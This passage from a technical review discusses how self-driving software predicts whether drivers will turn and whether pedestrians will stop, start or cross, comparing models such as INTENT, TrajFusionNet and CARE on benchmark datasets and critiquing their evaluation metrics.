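Indicators had less effect than heading, although Sluimer had expected them to be the main cue. They made people more likely to predict a turn and more confident, especially when the other car was directly ahead and its lights were easy to see. The laptop's limited resolution made the indicators harder to see from other positions. Hamilton, Waterson and Snell, whose 2014 study Sluimer cites, used videos of real traffic and found that indicators were the most important cue.

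Participants predicted "forward" more often when the car did not brake. Gentle and hard braking had similar effects, and braking did not clearly change people's confidence. Lane position had no measurable effect on the answers. Some participants used it when they guessed aloud early in the video, but stopped once they saw the car's heading. An offset that grew over time might have had more influence than a constant 0.2 m.

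### What human uncertainty implies for a predictor

In the Delft experiment, drivers rarely gave one direction a probability of 100%. When the other car was ahead, braking hard, pointing straight and not indicating, their average uncertainty was equivalent to giving one direction about 75% and another 25%. When its heading was 10 degrees to the left, the equivalent split was about 90% and 10%. To justify giving nearly 100% to one class in the first case, a predictor would need evidence that these drivers did not have, such as a lane marked for turning.

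But people's estimates would be a poor target for training. The simulated videos never showed where the car went, so nobody can tell whether an estimate of 75% was too high or too low. A predictor trained to copy the estimates would also learn to overlook turns by cars coming from the side. A better target is how often real drivers turn after approaching in the same way. If 60% of them turn left, the predictor should output 60%, whatever people would estimate.

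Sackmann and colleagues build their score from the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. This logarithm is 0 for a probability of 100%, −1 for 50% and about −3.3 for 10%, so the score penalises a confident mistake far more than an uncertain prediction. Counting correct classes would treat a 51% and a 99% prediction of a left turn the same if the car turns left.

Human accuracy gives a rough idea of how hard the task is. Participants in Hamilton and colleagues' study predicted correctly about 90% of the time when the car was within 20 m of the junction, and about 70% of the time at 30 to 50 m. At 10 m/s, a car is up to 2 seconds from the junction in the first case and 3 to 5 seconds in the second. A predictor with a lane map might do better at the longer distance, but it cannot detect a turn the driver has not yet decided to make.

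Developers could also use Sluimer's data to make simulated drivers misjudge turns as people do, which would make simulated tests of self-driving cars more realistic. When about to turn, the cars themselves could allow for the chance that a driver approaching from the side has not noticed their indicators.

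## Recognising whether someone will stop, wait or start moving

The trajectory of a pedestrian standing at the kerb doesn't change until the first step, whereas a driver's trajectory changes before a turn as the driver brakes, moves over and starts to steer.

### Four kinds of static road user

| Road user | Reason for standing still | What would start the movement | Cues outside the trajectory |
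|---|---|---|---|
| Parked car | Nobody is driving it | A driver getting in | A person in the driving seat, lights, an indicator |
| Car queuing at a red light | The light and the car in front | A green light and a gap ahead | The light, the rest of the queue |
| Pedestrian waiting to cross | Traffic | A gap, or a car that slows down | Head turned to the road, position at the kerb |
| Pedestrian chatting | The conversation | The end of the conversation | Body turned to the other person |

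All four can produce the same repeated coordinates, so a scheme based on positions has to put them in one class, unless measurement noise pushes some of them over INTENT's very low speed threshold. But a planner should treat them differently. The queuing car will almost certainly move within a minute or two, depending largely on the light. The parked car may not move for hours. The waiting pedestrian may step out as soon as the self-driving car slows down.

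People watching video can usually tell whether a pedestrian wants to cross. For the 2019 paper *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues collected 15 opinions on each of 1,842 pedestrians, and the average answer was exactly "not sure" for only ten of them. The hard cases included people at the kerb who were busy with a phone or a companion, and scenes with a bus stop next to a crossing.

### Stopping, starting and crossing

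Researchers work on three tasks that are easy to confuse:

- **Stop detection:** will a person who is walking come to a halt, for example at the kerb? If the software misses this, the car brakes for someone who was never going to enter the road.
- **Start detection:** will a person who is standing begin to move? If the software misses this, the car may brake too late.
- **Crossing prediction:** will the person cross in front of the car within the next few seconds?

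A pedestrian can start walking without crossing the road, for example by leaving a bus queue and walking off along the pavement. Even a perfect start detector would give no warning of a pedestrian who is already walking and steps off the pavement without pausing, because there is no start to detect.

### Why a standing person's positions reveal so little

*Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields* (2019) compares several models on clips of standing people, some of whom start walking. The clips come from JAAD, a set of 346 short dashcam videos. In the two seconds before the start, the better of two models that used only movement was right 46% of the time, no better than chance. In the second after the start, it was right 78% of the time. Adding information about the approaching vehicle raised these figures to 56% and 83%.

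Goldhammer, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Intentions of Vulnerable Road Users*, point out that people lean forward slightly before their first step, so head movement is an early sign that they are about to start walking. They tracked heads to within about 3 cm using cameras fixed around a junction, an accuracy that is hard to match from a moving car. Even so, their software did not recognise a start until an average of 130 milliseconds after the heel left the ground.

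That is often too late. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 1 m from the strip of road a self-driving car will pass over, and speeds up evenly to 1.4 m/s during the first second. The pedestrian reaches the strip after 1.2 seconds. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and would get there at the same moment, it is 12 m away when the pedestrian sets off, and just under 11 m away when its software recognises the start. With the half-second delay from the earlier braking example, even an emergency stop at 8 m/s² takes 11.25 m, so the car is still moving at about 2.7 m/s (10 km/h) when it reaches the pedestrian's path. If the software had recognised the start one second sooner, the car would have been 21 m away and could have stopped gently in 17.5 m. To gain that second, the software has to predict the start before the pedestrian takes a step, using something other than the trajectory.

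### What the head, the lights and the kerb add

*GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026) compared the pedestrians in PIE who crossed with those who did not, four seconds before the event. The last column below is calculated from its figures using Bayes' theorem, with a prior of 28%, the share of PIE's pedestrians who crossed in front of the car.

| Cue, 4 s before | Crossed | Did not cross | Probability of crossing, given the cue |
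|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the road | 73% | 37% | 43% |
| Moving towards the road | 38% | 30% | 33% |
| Standing still | 34% | 64% | 17% |

Standing still is evidence against crossing, but a third of the people who crossed were standing still four seconds earlier. Movement towards the road, which a trajectory records, barely distinguishes people who will cross from those who won't until the last two seconds. Head direction distinguishes them much sooner. Vinkestijn and You cite research showing that walkers turn their heads before their bodies, and that at crossings without signals more than 90% of pedestrians look at the approaching car before they cross. But many people look at the road and stay where they are, so looking raises the probability of crossing to only 43%.

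Other people already crossing and a red light facing the car are also early signs that a pedestrian will cross. The pedestrian's position relative to the kerb matters because the same posture means different things at the edge of the road and against a shop window. When Rasouli and colleagues gave their network the pedestrian's position and a picture cropped tightly around the person, it correctly identified whether the pedestrian intended to cross 73% of the time. A wider picture that included the immediate surroundings raised this to 79%.

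Vinkestijn and You used such cues to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. They gave a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, eight video frames with the pedestrian in a red box and asked it to check seven cues, including gaze, waiting and the traffic light. They then averaged the crossing probability it gave with that of a conventional network that uses positions and the car's speed. In predictions three seconds ahead on the PIE dataset, the combination was 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing model they retrained.

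On JAAD, which was not used for training, the vision-language model alone reached an AUC of 0.63 at four seconds, compared with 0.56 for the best competing method. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen person who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. An AUC of 0.63 is an improvement, but it is still too low for a car to rely on.

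All these cues depend on a clear view of the person. *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026) tested predictions on night-time dashcam clips from six cities. People were right 88% of the time, ChatGPT 79% and Gemini 60%.

### Classifying the motion first, then forecasting

Goldhammer and colleagues built an early system for starts and stops that works in two stages. They recorded 1,068 scenes of pedestrians and 494 of cyclists at one city junction. In the pedestrian scenes, 259 people waited, 336 started, 288 kept moving and 185 stopped.

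The software fits smooth curves to a person's forward and sideways velocity over the last second to reduce noise. A small neural network converts the curves into a score for each of four states: waiting, starting, moving and stopping. Four more networks, each trained only on scenes of one state, forecast the person's movement over the next 2.5 seconds. The software then adds the four forecasts together, weighting each by the score for its state.

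The classifier was right for 98.6% of the moments when people were waiting, 88.1% when they were walking, 77.1% when they were starting and 60.9% when they were stopping. It mistook 35% of the stopping moments for walking. The beginning of a stop is the hardest to recognise, because people also slow down a little when they turn or vary their pace.

The software still recognised stops further in advance than starts. With the threshold set so that nine in ten detections were correct, it recognised a stop 1.4 seconds before the heel came down on the last step. People slow down over several steps before they stop, and this is visible in their trajectory.

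The table gives the forecast errors in centimetres per second of look-ahead. An error of 22 means roughly 22 cm one second ahead and 44 cm two seconds ahead.

| Method | Waiting | Starting | Walking | Stopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 7.8 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 33.5 | 28.3 |
| One network for all states | 6.9 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Two stages | 4.7 | 34.4 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 21.9 |
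| Two stages, given the true state | 3.9 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 20.4 |

Learning from data improved the forecasts a lot, but classifying the state first hardly improved them further. The two-stage system was slightly better than the single network for people who were waiting or walking, but worse for starts and stops, the cases it was meant for. When the classifier misclassifies a stop as walking, most of the forecast comes from the wrong network. Even with the true state supplied, the two-stage system's average error was only 8% lower than the single network's. The single network had evidently learned most of the differences between the states without being given the state.

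*Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (Quintero, Parra and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite view, using separate models for walking, stopping, starting and standing because one general model is normally less accurate. Its method forecasts the positions of all the body's joints up to one second ahead, which may be harder for a general model than forecasting a single point on the head. Both studies are old, and Goldhammer and colleagues' networks were tiny by current standards, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. But the weakness they found, that the predicted class is least reliable just when the movement is changing, applies to any system that picks a class before it forecasts.

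### Predicting a crossing

Most recent work predicts directly whether a pedestrian will cross, without first recognising motion states. In the usual test, the predictor receives about half a second of dashcam video and must predict whether the person will start crossing one to two seconds later. "Position" here means the person's bounding box in the image, which also moves when the car moves, so it is not quite a trajectory seen from above.

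*TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025) first forecasts the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's own speed for the next two seconds. A second network processes the observed and forecast values together, a third processes video frames with the boxes drawn on them, and a final layer combines the results. Its successor, *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, September 2026), adds the distances and angles from the pedestrian to the road, the pavement and the most prominent vehicles and people nearby. Accuracy on PIE rose from 92% to 93%.

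*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that combines features describing the pedestrian's attention, position and situation. It was right 88% of the time on PSI 1.0 and 73% on the larger and more varied PSI 2.0. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) tested eight existing predictors on Indian streets, many of which have no signals or marked crossings.

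These studies are hard to compare because the share of people who cross varies so much between datasets. If most people cross, a predictor that always predicts crossing gets a high F1, so the table includes that score too. Rasouli and colleagues published the counts for PIE. The shares for JAAD and PSI are estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Test | Time before crossing | Share of "yes" cases | F1 | F1 of always "yes" | Positions alone tested |
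|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasouli and colleagues, intention on PIE | Not fixed | 77% | 87% | 87% | Yes, F1 73–76% |
| TrajFusionNet, PIE | 1–2 s | 28% | 86% | 44% | No |
| TrajFusionNet+, PIE | 1–2 s | 28% | 87% | 44% | No |
| TrajFusionNet+, JAAD | 1–2 s | About 18% | 73% | 30% | No |
| Ashayer and colleagues, PSI 1.0 | Not stated | About 59% | 90% | 74% | No |
| Ashayer and colleagues, PSI 2.0 | Not stated | About 62% | 78% | 77% | No |
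| Best predictor of Bokkasam and colleagues, IDD-PeD | 1–2 s | Not stated | 33% | Unknown | No |

In the 2019 test on PIE, the network was right 79% of the time about whether pedestrians wanted to cross. Always answering "yes" would be right almost as often, because viewers judged that 77% of the pedestrians wanted to cross, by the 2019 count. With positions alone, the network was right only 63% to 67% of the time.

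TrajFusionNet and its successor, TrajFusionNet+, do far better than the trivial score, but some of their advantage comes from using the filming car's speed as an input. Without the speed, TrajFusionNet+ identified 76% of the people who crossed in PIE instead of 88%. The human driver had probably already slowed down for many of them. A self-driving car can't use its own braking as evidence, because it decides whether to brake based on the prediction. When Landry and Akhloufi trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and JAAD together, again without the speed, its F1 on PIE fell to 77%.

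The PSI results have a similar problem, because some of the features come from explanations that people wrote after watching the videos, and a car on the road would not have those explanations. Removing the features about the situation cut the F1 on PSI 1.0 from 90% to 75%, while removing those about attention cut it to 88% and removing those about position cut it to 86%. The situation features include encoded text, so part of that drop to 75% may come from removing human opinion.

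On the Indian streets, a network called PCPA had the best AUC, 0.71, compared with 0.86 on PIE. At night its AUC fell to 0.65. Its F1 dropped much more sharply, from 77% on PIE to 33% on the Indian streets, which may be because a smaller share of the people in the Indian recordings crossed. Bokkasam and colleagues describe "rolling" crossings, in which people hesitate, pause or change direction after stepping into the road, and drivers often do not give way. In such traffic, a prediction of whether someone will cross can be out of date a second later.

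None of the four newer studies tested positions alone. Positions may be more useful than the 2019 figures suggest, at least for people who are already walking. Landry and Akhloufi mention an earlier network that matched the best results of its time using only bounding boxes. In one case involving a standing pedestrian, however, TrajFusionNet wrongly predicted that the person would not cross. The pedestrian was nearly motionless, close to a zebra crossing but not in front of it. When the car stopped to let others cross, the pedestrian quickly decided to walk across the road beside the crossing.

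Few studies test predictions far enough ahead for a vehicle to stop gently. Vinkestijn and You mention the 2018 Tempe crash as a case of late recognition. They counted 40 papers on crossing prediction, of which 14 tested predictions more than two seconds ahead and only seven reached four seconds. In one of those studies, F1 fell from 84% at one second ahead to 61% at four.

### Missed starts and false alarms

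A predictor outputs the probability that a pedestrian is about to step out, and its developers choose the threshold above which the car treats the pedestrian as about to do so. Lowering the threshold reduces missed starts but increases false alarms, in which the car slows for someone who stays put. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 175 cross, roughly the share in JAAD. The counts for TrajFusionNet+ are calculated from its published precision and recall.

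| Predictor | Crossings found | Crossings missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "won't cross" | 0 | 175 | 0 | 82.5% |
| TrajFusionNet+, trained on JAAD | 144 | 31 | 77 | 89% |
| TrajFusionNet+, trained on JAAD and PIE without the car's speed | 109 | 66 | 47 | 89% |
| Always "will cross" | 175 | 0 | 825 | 17.5% |

Both versions of TrajFusionNet+ are 89% accurate, but one misses more than twice as many people who cross as the other. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a missed crossing and a false alarm, which would make a vehicle slow down needlessly, as one error each. The version with more misses has 35 more missed crossings and 30 fewer false alarms, so it is the worse choice unless a false alarm does more harm than a missed crossing.

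Accuracy also rises when a test includes easy cases. TrajFusionNet was right 74% of the time on the part of JAAD that consists mostly of people crossing or about to cross, and 89% of the time on the full dataset, which adds about 2,100 people who are away from the road and do not cross.

The viewers of PIE show the opposite effect. If their judgements that someone wanted to cross had been used to forecast crossings, they would have missed only two of the 514 people who crossed, but raised 898 false alarms. Their accuracy would have been 51%, well below the 72% for always answering "won't cross". A cautious driver might still prefer the viewers' judgements, at least as a reason to watch someone more closely. Accuracy is easier to interpret when researchers publish a trivial baseline's score next to their own, as *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language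 Models* (2026) does. In its data, 59% of the samples show a pedestrian giving way, so a predictor has to be more than 59% accurate to do better than always giving that answer.

The threshold also affects how soon the software warns that someone is starting to move. Goldhammer and colleagues counted a whole scene as a false alarm if their software was wrong at even one moment before the person moved. They got the average delay of 130 milliseconds by accepting some false alarms. With a threshold strict enough to remove them all, the software recognised some starts only 0.4 seconds or more after the heel had left the ground. A car at 10 m/s travels at least 4 m in that time. The researchers cite accident research on cars travelling at 50 km/h, in which starting an emergency stop 160 milliseconds earlier cut the probability of an injury needing a hospital stay from 50% to 35%.

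## From class probabilities to a predicted path

A planner checks positions for collisions, so a predictor that gives "straight" 60% and "left" 40% still has to turn those probabilities into a path. INTENT forecasts one position per class and averages them, weighted by class probability. The average can lie where no road user would go. Many other predictors keep several paths instead, often without naming any classes.

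### Inside INTENT's network

For each observed position, INTENT receives the same speed, heading and sideways position that its labelling rule uses. The input for a pedestrian with eight observed positions is therefore three sequences of eight numbers, none of which depends on where in the scene the person is.

The network consists of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a fixed function to the next layer. INTENT makes a forecast in four steps:

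1. Three MLPs process one sequence each, and the software joins their outputs into a single list of numbers.
2. Another MLP converts this list into a shared representation, a new list of numbers that describes the movement.
3. A further MLP converts the representation into four scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities for static, straight, left and right.
4. For each future time step, a separate group of MLPs combines the representation with the last observed position and outputs four positions, one per class. The software multiplies each position by the probability of its class and adds up the results.

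A pedestrian forecast covers 12 time steps, so the network calculates 48 positions and averages them into 12.

Many older predictors forecast one step at a time and use each forecast as input for the next, so an early error affects every later position. INTENT avoids this by forecasting each time step separately. It uses the gates of an LSTM but starts with an empty memory at every time step, so no information passes from one forecast position to the next. The disadvantage is that nothing in the design forces the 12 positions to form a smooth path.

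### The three losses

Training adjusts the whole network to reduce a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = α × class loss + β × contrastive loss + path loss

The class loss is −ln p, as described earlier, where p is the probability of the labelled class. The path loss is the squared distance between the blended position and the true one, summed over the future time steps.

The contrastive loss deals with movements that fit more than one class. The software picks one pair of trajectories that should have similar scores and one pair that should not. Tang and Ma give straight and left as an example of classes that belong close together, and static and straight as an example of classes that belong apart. If s₁ is the similarity within the first pair and s₂ the similarity within the second, the loss is:

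−ln [ exp(s₁ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T)) ]

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of four scores. It is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions and −1 when they are exactly opposite. T is a setting called the temperature, between 0.06 and 0.1 in the published results. With T = 0.1, similarities of 0.9 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second give a loss of 0.05. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 3.05.

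The class loss pushes straight and left apart, while the contrastive loss pulls them together. A network can partly satisfy both by splitting the probability between the two classes. Suppose it gives one trajectory scores of 4 for straight, 3 for left, 0 for right and −2 for static, and another 3, 4, 0 and −2. Their similarity is 0.97, even though the most probable class differs. The first trajectory gets 72% for straight and 26% for left, and the second gets the reverse. Confident scores of 8, 0, 0, −2 and 0, 8, 0, −2 would have a similarity of only 0.06.

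INTENT's probabilities for straight and left may therefore be closer to even than the evidence justifies. Tang and Ma do not compare the probabilities with how often each class occurred, so INTENT's calibration is unknown.

### The trouble with blending

Suppose a car is approaching a junction. INTENT's output for "straight" puts it at (20, 0) at the end of the forecast, 20 m ahead, and its output for "left" puts it at (12, 10). With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the blended position is:

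(0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12, 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10) = (16.8, 4)

This point is on neither path and may be on the corner of the pavement or in the oncoming lane.

If the two outputs and their probabilities are correct, the expected errors are as follows:

| Forecast | Error if the car goes straight | Error if it turns left | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight only, (20, 0) | 0 m | 12.8 m | 5.1 m | 65.6 m² |
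| Left only, (12, 10) | 12.8 m | 0 m | 7.7 m | 98.4 m² |
| Blend, (16.8, 4) | 5.1 m | 7.7 m | 6.1 m | 39.4 m² |

The blend has the lowest average squared error, which the path loss measures, so training pushes the model toward it. But always forecasting "straight" would score better on ADE and FDE, which measure distance without squaring it.

A planner could use both paths and their probabilities. If the self-driving car's path passes close to (12, 10), the two-path forecast gives a 40% chance of a conflict there, while the blended forecast puts the other car 7.7 m from that point.

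INTENT calculates a position for each of the four classes and averages them into one forecast. The path loss compares only this average with the true position, so if a developer uses the four positions separately, the "left" output may not be a plausible left turn. It probably resembles one if the network was often nearly certain of "left" during training, because that output then made up almost the whole forecast.

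Tang and Ma tested a version that used only the position for the most probable class, and report that the complete, blended INTENT was more accurate. This is likely because many people in the pedestrian recordings drift gently to one side, so a path halfway between straight and left is realistic for them. Averaging does more harm at a road junction, where drivers take one road or the other.

Other predictors that output a single path have similar trouble with turns. In *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026) show examples in which their network correctly predicts the initial direction of a turn but forecasts a gentler curve than the person follows. They say this is expected of a model that outputs only one path.

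### INTENT's results

On the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings, INTENT had an average ADE of 0.48 m and an average FDE of 0.96 m. The best of the 12 other single-path predictors that Tang and Ma list, FvTraj (2020), had errors of 0.50 m and 1.04 m. The table below adds SingularTrajectory (2024), using figures from *Agent-Centric Social Trajectory Prediction* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), where it had the lowest single-path errors in the comparison. Each cell gives ADE and FDE in metres.

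| Scene | INTENT | FvTraj | SingularTrajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 0.86 / 1.62 | 0.62 / 1.23 | 0.72 / 1.23 |
| Hotel | 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 1.10 | 0.27 / 0.50 |
| University | 0.51 / 1.07 | 0.57 / 1.19 | 0.57 / 1.12 |
| Zara 1 | 0.42 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.93 |
| Zara 2 | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.73 |
| Stated average | 0.48 / 0.96 | 0.50 / 1.04 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

INTENT's lead over FvTraj depends on the Hotel scene. Over the other four scenes, FvTraj has the lower average ADE, at 0.50 m against 0.53 m. INTENT's stated average also differs slightly from the average of the five scenes in the table, which is 0.47 and 0.94 m. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and Ma give 0.53 and 1.15 m for the university scene, which fits the stated average.

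Schöller and colleagues found that most people in the Hotel scene walk along a different axis from people in the other scenes, so a network trained on the others learns movement patterns that are wrong for Hotel. In their test, the constant-velocity predictor had an ADE of 0.27 m on Hotel, while an LSTM had 2.91 m. INTENT's inputs probably make it less dependent on a scene's layout, though it still receives the last observed position as raw coordinates.

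Tang and Ma use the constant-velocity predictor for the car data but leave it out of their pedestrian comparison, although they cite Schöller and colleagues. In Schöller and colleagues' test, the predictor had an average ADE of 0.39 m and an FDE of 0.83 m, both lower than INTENT's. But their test, unlike Tang and Ma's, also counted people who stayed in view for as few as two future positions, and short forecasts are easier. It is therefore unclear whether INTENT does better on pedestrians than assuming they will keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction.

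On KITTI, INTENT had an ADE of 0.17 m at one second and 1.46 m at four seconds. The next-lowest ADEs, 0.20 m and 1.54 m, came from a linear regression, which predicts each future coordinate as a weighted sum of the observed ones. Its errors were lower than those of all the older neural networks for which Tang and Ma list an ADE. At four seconds, INTENT's FDE was 3.85 m and the next lowest was 4.45 m.

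On the Stanford drone videos, INTENT's ADE was 19.6 pixels and its FDE 39.1 pixels. The lowest ADE and FDE among the four models compared with it were 21.9 and 41.4 pixels.

INTENT was also faster to train, averaging 278 seconds per pedestrian scene, compared with 521 seconds for an LSTM and 5,438 seconds for a transformer, a larger type of network that weighs all parts of its input against one another. A forecast took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 0.035 for the LSTM and 0.406 for the transformer. The speed advantage matters more for training than for driving, because a car at 10 m/s travels only about 4 mm in the time the transformer takes to make a forecast.

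To find out what each loss contributes, Tang and Ma retrained the network without the class loss, without the contrastive loss and without either. Their chart shows that removing both losses gave the largest errors in most cases, and that restoring the class loss usually helped more than restoring the contrastive loss. Raising the weight of the class loss from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the errors, but raising it further made them slightly worse. The labels therefore seem to improve the position forecasts, unless the class loss is weighted too heavily.

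Tang and Ma chose different loss weights and learning rates for each scene. A self-driving car needs one predictor that works on streets it was not tuned for, so INTENT may perform worse in use than it did in these tests.

### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

INTENT appeared in March 2025, but the methods it is compared with on the pedestrian data date from 2016 to 2021. It still compares surprisingly well with newer single-path results. Its ADE is lower than SingularTrajectory's in four of the five scenes, and Wu and colleagues' own predictor, published in May 2026, has average errors of 0.49 and 0.95 m. Single-path forecasts for these recordings appear to have nearly stopped improving.

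Most researchers now report the best of 20 forecasts, and those scores have also converged. In *ART* (2026), nine of the ten predictors listed have an average ADE of 0.20 or 0.21 m. Wu and colleagues also report 0.20 m, with an FDE of 0.32 m. Scores this close are little help in judging which predictor is better. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges the bias described earlier but uses the score anyway because it is the established test.

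Mixing single-path and best-of-20 scores can make a predictor look much better than it is. Al-Tawil and colleagues report a single-path ADE of 0.29 m, well below the other single-path results, but this should not count as a single-path record. Some of the figures they list for other predictors match published best-of-20 scores, and their illustrations show a spread of sampled paths with the best one highlighted.

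For cars, Waymo's dataset and Argoverse 2 are far larger than KITTI and include maps, but Tang and Ma did not test INTENT on either.

### How often the class is right

Tang and Ma do not report how accurately INTENT predicts its four classes. The plots described earlier show that paths bend further as the probability of a turn rises, but not how often the most probable class was correct.

A more recent study, *CARE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measures this for almost the same four classes. It trained a network to classify the movements of pedestrians and cyclists as straight, left, right or stop. The network was correct 84.0% of the time, and 80.6% of the time in a combination of rainfall and time of day that was missing from its training data.

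These figures are less impressive than they look. Gao and colleagues label a person "stop" if their average speed at the end of the observed part is below 0.25, and the network receives that speed as an input. A short program could apply the same rule, label everyone else "straight" and be right for the 83.1% of the test set that belongs to those two classes. All six networks they compare with CARE scored lower.

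CARE may still be more useful than the short program, which would miss every turn. CARE's training gives extra weight to the rarer classes, so the network may recognise many turns but mislabel some straight paths as a result. Overall accuracy is not enough to tell how many turns it recognises.

CARE's probabilities are also well calibrated under familiar conditions, where its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The gap rose to 9 points in the unfamiliar conditions. CARE does not forecast a path, so its results don't show how much predicting the correct class would improve a path forecast.

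### Separate classes for direction and speed

INTENT's "left" class covers drivers who turn at very different speeds. Several predictors therefore use one set of classes for direction and another for speed. With three classes in each set, six labels cover nine combinations, such as turning left while braking.

In *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply this to pedestrians. They label direction as left, right or unchanged, with a threshold of 0.2 m/s in sideways speed, and speed as accelerating, decelerating or normal, with a threshold of 0.5 m/s². One network estimates both labels from the observed part of the path. A diffusion model then generates the predicted path. It starts with random numbers and removes the randomness in steps until a plausible path remains.

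At each step, the diffusion model makes one estimate with the labels and one without them, then combines the two, weighted 90% and 10% respectively. Unlike INTENT's blending, this lets the classes influence the forecasts without forcing "left" and "straight" into a single average, because each run produces one path and further runs can produce others.

Liu and colleagues retrained the model without each set of classes:

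| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 0.23 m | 0.41 m |
| Speed only | 0.24 m | 0.46 m |
| Direction only | 0.26 m | 0.43 m |
| Neither | 0.29 m | 0.46 m |

Speed classes affected the average error more than direction classes did, while direction classes affected the final error more. This is plausible because a wrong direction takes a person further off course with every step. But the classes may contribute less than the table suggests. When Liu and colleagues set the weight of the label-based estimate to zero without retraining the model, the errors rose only to 0.25 and 0.44 m. Differences of one or two centimetres could also be due to chance.

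Wei and Wang (2024), in *Intention-based and Risk-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Complex Traffic Scenarios*, classify vehicle movements by direction (left, straight or right) and speed (accelerating, constant or decelerating). Their network feeds features based on the class probabilities into its path forecaster, which produces several possible futures for all the vehicles together. Each future has its own probability, so the network does not have to average positions.

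Removing the classes raised the ADE from 1.14 m to 1.29 m in scenes without a collision, but only from 1.39 m to 1.40 m in scenes with one. The classes helped less in collision scenes, where good forecasts matter most, perhaps because a driver about to crash often swerves or brakes in ways that a normal "left" or "decelerating" does not describe. Removing the part of the network that models how vehicles affect one another raised the ADE much more, to 1.60 m in scenes without a collision and 1.80 m in scenes with one.

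Turns also remained harder to predict than straight driving. For five-second forecasts, the ADE was 2.53 m for vehicles going straight, 4.86 m for left turns and 4.75 m for right turns.

### Predictors without named classes

A predictor can forecast several distinct paths without labelling any of them as a manoeuvre such as "left". One approach is to forecast a set of goals, meaning places where the road user might be at the end of the prediction horizon, and then a path to each. Wu and colleagues' network proposes 20 endpoints for each pedestrian and assigns each a probability. A diffusion model then refines an initial path to each endpoint.

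The training method prevents the averaging that affects INTENT. The software finds the proposed endpoint closest to the true one and corrects only the path to that proposal. In the junction example, suppose the car ends up at (13, 9). The proposal at (12, 10) is 1.4 m away and the proposal at (20, 0) is 11.4 m away, so the software adjusts the left path and leaves the straight path unchanged. A second loss raises the probability of the closest proposal. Wu and colleagues also add a penalty when two endpoints are too close together, since the network could otherwise produce 20 nearly identical endpoints.

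Other predictors start from typical movements in the training data. MTR, whose errors on U-turns were described earlier, clusters recorded endpoints into 64 groups and starts from the centre of each group. According to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), it does this separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Some predictors, such as MultiPath, start from whole typical paths instead of endpoints and learn to adjust them to the scene.

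Sixty-four endpoints can distinguish a slow left turn from a fast one, and a U-turn from both, without rules for labelling them. But clustering ignores the road layout, so at a junction with no road on the left, many of MTR's endpoints are in places a car cannot go. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* uses the map to choose more realistic endpoints for vehicles.

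MTR connects each starting point to a query, a list of numbers that the network combines with information about the scene to produce one candidate path. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Waymo's MultiPath++, which instead learns its starting points during training. A learned query can adapt to the movements in the data, but its meaning is hard to state because the same query might produce a left turn at one junction and a slow straight path at another.

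Dropping the named classes does not make a single forecast much better. Wu and colleagues' single-path errors of 0.49 and 0.95 m are almost the same as INTENT's. The benefit is in predicting several possible paths, where their best-of-20 errors of 0.20 and 0.32 m are lower than the 0.23 and 0.41 m that Liu and colleagues report with named classes. The two predictors differ in many other ways, so this gap does not measure the effect of the named classes alone.

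Predicted paths are harder to read than class probabilities, but developers can recover much of the readability by applying a labelling rule to the paths. Suppose a predictor gives six paths probabilities of 40%, 20%, 15%, 12%, 8% and 5%, and the rule labels the second and fourth "left". The probability of a left turn is then 20% + 12% = 32%. This works only if the predictor's probabilities are reliable and its paths include every turn that matters. If none of the six paths goes right, the calculated probability of a right turn is zero.

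### Classes in language-based driving models

Named classes are used again in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and text as input and output text and a driving path. In these models, the classes usually describe what the self-driving car itself is about to do.

Nvidia's Alpamayo is one such model. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo first writes a short explanation linking a driving decision to its causes. A second network then uses the images and this explanation to turn random numbers into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which the software converts into a path. Alpamayo can write its decision in free text instead of choosing from a fixed list.

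Researchers still use fixed lists to prepare and check such models:

- *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with driving through roadworks, uses a language model to label recordings. The model has to choose a speed decision and a direction decision from 28 categories before it writes an explanation.
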